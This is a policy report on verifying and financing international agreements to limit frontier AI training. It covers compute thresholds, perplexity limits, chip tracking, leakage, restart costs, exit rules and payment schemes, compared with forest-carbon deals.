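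The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues regulates both training runs and groups of chips. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a monitored facility. If each H100 performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10^24, so inspectors can concentrate on larger sites.

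### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers measure the models themselves, comparing them by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

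Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises them.

One problem with a perplexity limit is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining result, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

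Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could make its figure worse at almost no cost without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this held under a limit, four years of restraint would still allow roughly two years' worth of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies, which would put all their effort into whatever the limit did not restrict.

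Gaming is a bigger worry in a paid agreement than in a voluntary one, because a state that earns $1 billion a year for keeping a measurement within a set limit has a much stronger reason to distort it than a developer that wants to be careful. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A seller would find it harder to distort all of these together, but the buyer would need access to the model to check them.

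### What satellites, records and inspectors can show

Satellite images can show that a large data centre is under construction, and roughly how fast the work is going. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with company statements for two sites, Khazna's in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee. At both sites, the activity on the ground did not match the companies' announcements. A buyer could use such images to check a state's claims about its data centres, much as donors can check a government's forest maps.

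Satellite images of a data center don't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. They can show a breach of a forest agreement, because the breach is the clearing of trees, but a breach of an agreement not to build frontier AI would be a computation inside the building.

Inspectors therefore have to go inside. Scher and colleagues would at first give them continuous physical access to the chips, so they could tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later do some of this checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses two difficulties with any such system. A state has to reveal enough to convince the other side without giving away secrets, and it is harder to prove that something is not happening than to prove that it is.

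Inspectors also need to know which buildings to enter. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. Most of the chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power station produces, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would lead to the rest. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites and let each other's auditors in. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

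The estimate assumes that both governments cooperate, that they can make chip companies open their records, and that those records show where the chips are now. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about a third of China's computing capacity, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s. If inspectors could miss no more than 1.5 per cent of that total, or 30,000, they would have to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled chips even if they found every other chip in the country.

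Many of those chips will have worn out by 2029, when the scenario's deal begins, and auditors in the factories could track new ones from the start. The 98.5 per cent figure is therefore more plausible for a deal that has been running for some years than for a new one. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI.

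### Is AI easier to police than a forest?

The best argument that stopping frontier AI development is easier than stopping deforestation starts with the supply chain. A few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. A frontier data centre also needs a large power supply, whereas anyone with a chainsaw can clear a hectare of forest. A government that wants to stop training has to control a small number of companies, while Brazil has to restrain ranchers across a region of about 5 million square kilometres. The government can also put pressure on those companies through their executives, bank accounts and export licences.

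The strongest argument that a halt to frontier AI is harder to verify than forest protection starts with the consequences of missing a violation. If a satellite misses 50 hectares of clearing, the buyer loses the carbon in those 50 hectares, but if inspectors miss one training run, the whole agreement may have failed. A cleared patch is also still visible a year later, while a finished training run leaves no mark on the landscape. Finally, anyone can photograph the Amazon by satellite without Brazil's permission, but most of the evidence about AI is inside buildings that companies and armed forces want to keep closed.

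The supply-chain argument is convincing as long as dangerous systems need tens of thousands of chips. It weakens as that number falls, and eventually the comparison would favour forests.

### Leakage through chips, rented computing and people

A national chip count, like a national forest account, includes whatever moves from one province to another and misses what moves abroad. Chips that a state declines to buy are an obvious example, because the manufacturer can sell them to somebody else. The earlier leakage formula for timber can be turned round for a buyer who leaves the market:

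leakage share = |E| ÷ (e + |E|)

As before, e measures how strongly producers react to the price, and |E| how strongly the other buyers do. When chip factories are working at full capacity, a slightly lower price hardly changes their output, so e is small. If e is 0.2 and |E| is 1, other buyers take 83 per cent of the chips that the state gives up. These elasticities are invented, but they show why paying one customer at a time would do little to reduce the world's total number of chips. The limit has to apply at the factories, or to most of the large buyers together.

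A state can also use chips that it does not host. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it can use remotely in other countries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out rented computing, which American export rules generally permit. The parties to an agreement have to choose whether to count chips by location or by user. If a state with 100,000 chips at home shuts down 40,000 and rents 40,000 abroad, its territorial count falls by 40 per cent but its computing power stays the same. Counting by user would correct this, but the payer would need customer records from a country that may not have signed the agreement.

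Companies and researchers can move too. If a state closes its frontier programme, some of its staff will look for similar work in countries outside the deal. An experienced researcher may help an entire foreign programme catch up, whereas a logger who crosses a border clears about as much forest as he did at home. Scher and colleagues would restrict certain kinds of AI research as well as training, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. A buyer could also pay for jobs in permitted work, such as testing existing models, so that fewer people have a reason to leave.

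Leakage through openly released models has no parallel in forests. When clearing moves from Vietnam to a neighbour, Vietnam still keeps its own trees. But when a developer outside the agreement publishes a model for download, it is available in member states the same day, and nobody can recall it. Members could comply fully and still face the risk they were paid to avoid. An agreement that covers only what its members build therefore protects them poorly unless it also attracts or restrains the most capable developers who publish their models.

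### Why restarting gets cheaper

A government that ends a forest agreement still has to clear the land hectare by hectare, much as it would have before, but a developer leaving an AI agreement can use every improvement in chips and methods made since the agreement began. At a threefold saving each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million after five years, before counting any fall in chip prices. If restrictions on research meant that each threefold saving took two years, the cost would still drop to about $64 million.

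The same trend weakens the treaty's thresholds. A model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and would then require no approval. Whoever manages the agreement would have to keep lowering the limits, which would bring more and more ordinary computing under inspection.

Agreements differ in how much computing hardware would remain if they collapsed. In Plan A, countries slow software progress but keep adding chips, and total computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal could therefore take about two weeks. As a safeguard, the scenario has each country put its data centres where the other could destroy them. But a government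 might hesitate to destroy the other's data centres when its own economy depended on the same arrangement. Capping the total number of chips and destroying the surplus would leave much less hardware for resuming development.

### How an agreement might end

Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose had been achieved and the restrictions could end. The treaties mostly describe how an unhappy member can leave. An AI agreement needs rules for both, because most proposals treat the limits as temporary.

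Finke compares several conditions for relaxing the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safer, and developers can spend the final years preparing to restart. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is much more relevant but harder to judge. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but systems held below a limit may be harmless for reasons that no longer apply above it.

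Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If members cannot agree on those conditions in time, they may extend the limits by two years or let them end. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. The notice period is meant for cases where an outsider suddenly starts catching up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

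Some critics of Plan A think that better monitoring would not fix its main weakness. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can help show that a state has broken a rule, but does not give either state a reason to keep accepting the rules as technology, leaders and relative power change. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan lacks decision-making procedures. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at about 50 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a secret project that reaches the level of top human experts undetected. By those estimates, open departure is the larger risk, and it is the one that payments might reduce.

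### Why a buffer pool does not carry over

A forest buffer pool works because carbon stored in one forest can make up for carbon lost from another, but if one state trains a dangerous system, other states' restraint does not offset the harm.

This also changes how much each state's restraint is worth to the buyer. Suppose ten states each have an independent 10 per cent chance of building such a system, and the first system built does all the damage. The chance that at least one state builds it is 65 per cent. Paying one state to stop lowers this to 61 per cent, a drop of about four percentage points. Paying nine lowers it to 10 per cent, and paying the tenth removes the remaining ten points. The last state to sign therefore has the strongest bargaining position, unlike in a forest scheme, where the buyer still gets full value from the other countries if one stays out.

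A safety margin is the nearest thing to a buffer. If negotiators thought danger began at 10^26 operations, they could set the limit at 10^24, so that a small breach would do no harm. But the computation needed to reach a given capability is falling, which would use up that margin in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues also concede that nobody knows where the danger begins.

Severe penalties, which might seem the natural response to a harm this large, would make false alarms more damaging. If inspectors visited monthly and wrongly suspected a breach on 1 per cent of visits, a five-year agreement would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A contract that cancelled everything at the first suspicion would probably not last, so the state would need a chance to explain and the buyer a quick second inspection.

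### Yearly rent, escrow and phased payment

A yearly rent suits a promise that either side may end, but the amount has to change as the cost of restarting falls. In the earlier example, a system costs $10 billion to build and brings in $11 billion. Suppose that the whole cost is computing, that this cost falls by two-thirds each year, and that the system keeps its value because everyone else has stopped too.

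| Years since the agreement began | Cost of building | Gain from breaking the agreement | Yearly rent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 | $3.3 billion | $7.7 billion | $770 million |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $9.9 billion | $990 million |
| 3 | $0.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $1.06 billion |

The last column shows the rent that, if paid forever, would match the gain at a 10 per cent discount rate. A rent fixed at the start would be far too low after a year, but the rent needed would never exceed $1.1 billion unless the system became more valuable. The buyer should also pay in small instalments. If it paid $1 billion every January and the state gave four months' notice the next day, the buyer would have paid for eight months of restraint it never received.

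With escrow, the buyer deposits money with a third party, which releases it when inspectors confirm that the state has kept its promise. This also protects the state against late payment, and could have prevented Norway's long delay in paying Indonesia. The deposit deters a breach only if it is larger than what the state would gain by breaking the agreement, and it could not repair the damage if deterrence failed. It also stops deterring once it is released, because the state can then take the money and start building. A buyer that wants restraint to continue would have to make a new deposit before the old one is released.

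Payments could follow the phases of REDD+, with one sum for declaring every large stock of chips, another for admitting inspectors, and most of the money for restraint that the inspectors have confirmed. Indonesia took three years to complete the first phase of its agreement with Norway, which is a long time when the cost of building falls threefold each year. The early payments would still be useful if the state then withdrew, because the buyer could check its declaration against chip manufacturers' sales records and learn how far to trust other states' declarations.
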